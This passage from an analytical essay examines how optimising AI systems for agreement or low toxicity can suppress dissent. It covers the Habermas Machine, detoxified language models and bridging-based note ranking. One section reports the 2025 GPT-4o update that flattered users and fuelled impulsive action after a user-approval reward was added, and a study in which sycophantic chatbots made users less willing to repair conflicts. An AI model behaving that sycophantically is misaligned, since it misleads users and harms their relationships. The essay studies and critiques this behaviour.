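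The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with statements by human mediators, and participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, but the researchers had trained them and offered them a bonus for success. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of whether the statements included the minority view did not differ significantly.

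To measure the minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues used a second model to place each text on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with the question. They then calculated which weighted average of the majority's and minority's positions best matched the group statement. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the one revised after the criticisms, so the revision moved towards the minority but stayed on the majority's side. In the three main sets of experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time.

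A second round of optimisation therefore gave the minority more influence, probably because the system used their objections to decide what to change. If the system had counted objections as conflict, optimisation would have favoured discouraging them. But the measure covers only where a text falls between agreement and disagreement, so it can't show whether a particular reason or an alternative proposal survived.

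Participants' own views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the difference between the shares of people on each side, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one person joining the majority in every five discussions. Among discussions that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority in 20% to 26%. When people in another experiment only read and rated each other's opinions, group agreement did not change.

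Such convergence could reflect persuasion or conformity, which look the same in Friedkin and Johnsen's model. Here, participants gave their ratings privately and did not talk to each other, which removes much of the pressure to conform. According to the essay, they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. People who saw more statements on the majority's side were not significantly more likely to move towards the majority. These findings favour persuasion, but the participants had little at stake, and the essay leaves open whether people would behave the same way in a real political dispute. The researchers removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, so the results provide little evidence about the most bitter conflicts.

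### Criticism of agreement as a goal

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine's design doesn't allow a discussion to end without agreement, or with the two sides recognising that they can't reconcile their positions. He adds that participants never argue with each other, so the system takes their preferences as given instead of helping them form preferences by exchanging reasons. He also thinks the designers misread Habermas, for whom people must be open to agreement but need not reach it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe makes a similar argument about Habermas.

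Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* criticises the evaluation because the designers built the system to produce agreement and then treated agreement as evidence that the deliberation had worked. This criticism applies to the endorsement ratings and the rise in group agreement, but less to the minority's weight in the statements, which the system did not directly optimise.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of the objection about agreement. They wrote that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process even if they still disagree. The essay gives the example of a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. It also treats the system's statements as proposals that people can revise or reject. This is a good reply to the claim that the design excludes disagreement, because a statement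 that describes a dispute can win the vote. But nothing in the system separately favours such a statement, so a smoother one wins if people rank it higher.

*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation gives people no chance to build such relationships. Neither endorsement ratings nor the minority's weight would reveal this loss.

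### What could happen in larger groups

The experiments used groups of about five people. According to the essay, optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance." Suppose each person has a 95% chance of accepting any specific claim, independently of the other people and claims. In a group of five, the chance that everyone accepts a statement with four claims is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In a group of 100, even a statement with one claim has only a 0.6% chance. A system that needed everyone's acceptance would therefore do best with statements that make almost no specific claims. The Habermas Machine does not require unanimity, so the effect there would be weaker.

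The essay suggests working in stages when a group is large. For example, 1,000 residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements into one. This would let residents inspect the statements at every stage.

Repeated summarising could also lose the views of a substantial minority. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents share an objection and sit at random tables, and each statement mentions the objection only if at least three of its ten sources do. About 7% of the table statements would then mention it, and about 3% of the cluster statements. The final statement would have about a 0.2% chance of mentioning it. The Habermas Machine gave minorities more weight than this rule does, so the example does not predict its results. Passing every objection upwards in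 a separate list would avoid the problem.

### Detoxification and minority dialects

Reducing offensive language is another way to reduce conflict. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods of making GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. They measured how well the detoxified models predicted harmless tweets in African-American English and equivalent tweets in what they call White-Aligned English.

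They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. If one text has three times the perplexity of another, the model gives about a third as much probability to a typical next token in the first text as in the second.

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of one detoxification method. With no detoxification, the model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. As the strength increased, the ratio rose to almost 400, and the model became almost useless for predicting African-American English.

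A different method steered the model's writing with a toxicity classifier. It raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

The simplest of the four methods generated ten continuations of a prompt and returned the least toxic, which is best-of-10 with a toxicity score as the proxy. Xu and colleagues asked people to compare outputs for 50 prompts in each dialect. With all four methods, the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English, so some quality was lost even under mild selection.

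Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Annotators are often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so classifiers also learn to associate the names of those groups with toxicity. Stronger optimisation worsens the effects of these errors.

Speaking a dialect is not dissent, but people often have to name a group to object to how others treat it. Xu and colleagues mention Microsoft's Zo chatbot, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. A system with that restriction could not help someone write a complaint about discrimination against Muslims, however politely they phrased it.

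These experiments used a model that is now very old. Current developers may use better data and methods, but the problem may remain. The essay on AI mediation cites two 2024 studies to support its concern that language models may predict people's preferences less accurately when those people write in non-standard English. In the Habermas Machine, such an error would distort a participant's predicted vote, so the system could represent some people badly even if it gave every vote equal weight.

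### Chatbots that agree with the user

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. In its first statement, copied to a forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI launched it after favourable tests with users.

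An invented example shows how a new reward can change a system's behaviour without any increase in optimisation pressure. Suppose a candid response scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w, the flattering response wins when

0.6 + 0.9w > 1.0 + 0.4w

which means w must be above 0.8. At 0.75 more pressure favours the candid response, and at 0.85 it favours the flattering one. OpenAI's explanation fits this pattern, because it describes a change in the proxy. It does not tell us how much optimisation it took to produce the flattery, or whether a smaller amount would have been harmless.

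*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested how flattering chatbots affect disputes between people. Participants read or took part in a conversation with a chatbot that either tended to side with the user or did not. Those who had the flattering chatbot were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, by 28% when the conversation was hypothetical and by 10% when they chatted with the model themselves.

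An exploratory analysis suggests a reason. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view, so it raised fewer of the objections that person might have made. A chatbot that disagrees less with its user can therefore make it harder for the user to settle a dispute with someone else.

Participants also rated the flattering chatbot's responses more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judged its chatbot by these measures would see flattery as an improvement. The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they later made peace. They also compared only two kinds of chatbot, so they can't show whether a small amount of extra agreeableness would help or do harm.

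### Rewarding approval from opposing sides

Some systems reward agreement without treating disagreement as a fault. The best-known is Community Notes on the social media platform X. Users write notes that correct a post or add context, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The essay on AI mediation cites research that found this kind of fact-checking effective at identifying low-quality information.

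To see what such a system might leave out, suppose there are two opposing sides and a note's score is its approval rate among the side that likes it less. The numbers below are invented, and X's actual formula is more complicated.

| Note | Approval on side A | Approval on side B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but trivial detail | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Useful correction that both sides accept | 70% | 65% | 65% |
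| Accurate correction that embarrasses side A | 25% | 90% | 25% |
| False attack on side A | 5% | 70% | 5% |

At a threshold of 20%, the platform hides only the false attack. At 50%, it also hides an accurate correction, and at 75% it publishes only the trivial detail. Raising the threshold is a form of optimisation pressure, and in this example stronger pressure removes valuable notes as well as the harmful one.

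Unlike a system that minimised disagreement, this one would not gain from discouraging people whose notes are rejected, because a note's score depends only on how people rate that note. Those writers can also keep arguing elsewhere. But the platform does not show readers accurate notes that one side refuses to accept, and these may be the notes they most need to see. If writers learn which notes succeed, they may stop writing contentious ones, and readers would then miss more of these accurate notes even if the threshold stayed the same. A small group that belongs to neither side may also have little influence on the score.

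Bakker and colleagues tested a similar rule. They compared choosing the statement with the highest average agreement against choosing the one that would best satisfy the least satisfied person, and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest rating. But their statements were compromises for small groups. The rule matters much more in the example of the notes, where the embarrassing correction has an average approval of 57.5%, so a platform that used averages with a 50% threshold would publish it.

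### Separate results and one measured curve

All the selection methods here applied mild pressure compared with the reward-model experiments. By the standard formula, best-of-10 gives a KL divergence from the base policy of about 1.4 nats, best-of-16 about 1.8 and best-of-32 about 2.5, while Gao and colleagues went up to about 10. At these lower levels, the systems that predicted each person's agreement preserved or increased dissenters' influence, by the measures used, but the toxicity filter already handled one dialect worse. The choice of proxy therefore seems to matter at least as much as the amount of pressure, though the studies can't be compared directly because they measured different things.

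Of these studies, only the one by Xu and colleagues varied the strength of optimisation over a wide range, and it measured how well a model handled a dialect rather than whether dissent survived. Any claim about where the other systems would start to lose valued dissent is inferred from separate results, not measured directly.

Researchers could measure such a curve by having the Habermas Machine choose among 1, 16 and 1,000 candidate statements, then asking people in the minority whether the winning statement included their main objection. If the share who said yes fell from 60% to 50% between two of these levels, about 390 answers at each level would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall at 5% significance. With groups of five and an average minority of 29%, that would take roughly 270 discussions per level, or somewhat more because people in the same group would give similar answers.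 The main experiments by Tessler and colleagues included 803 discussions that began with disagreement, so a study of about the same size could test all three levels.
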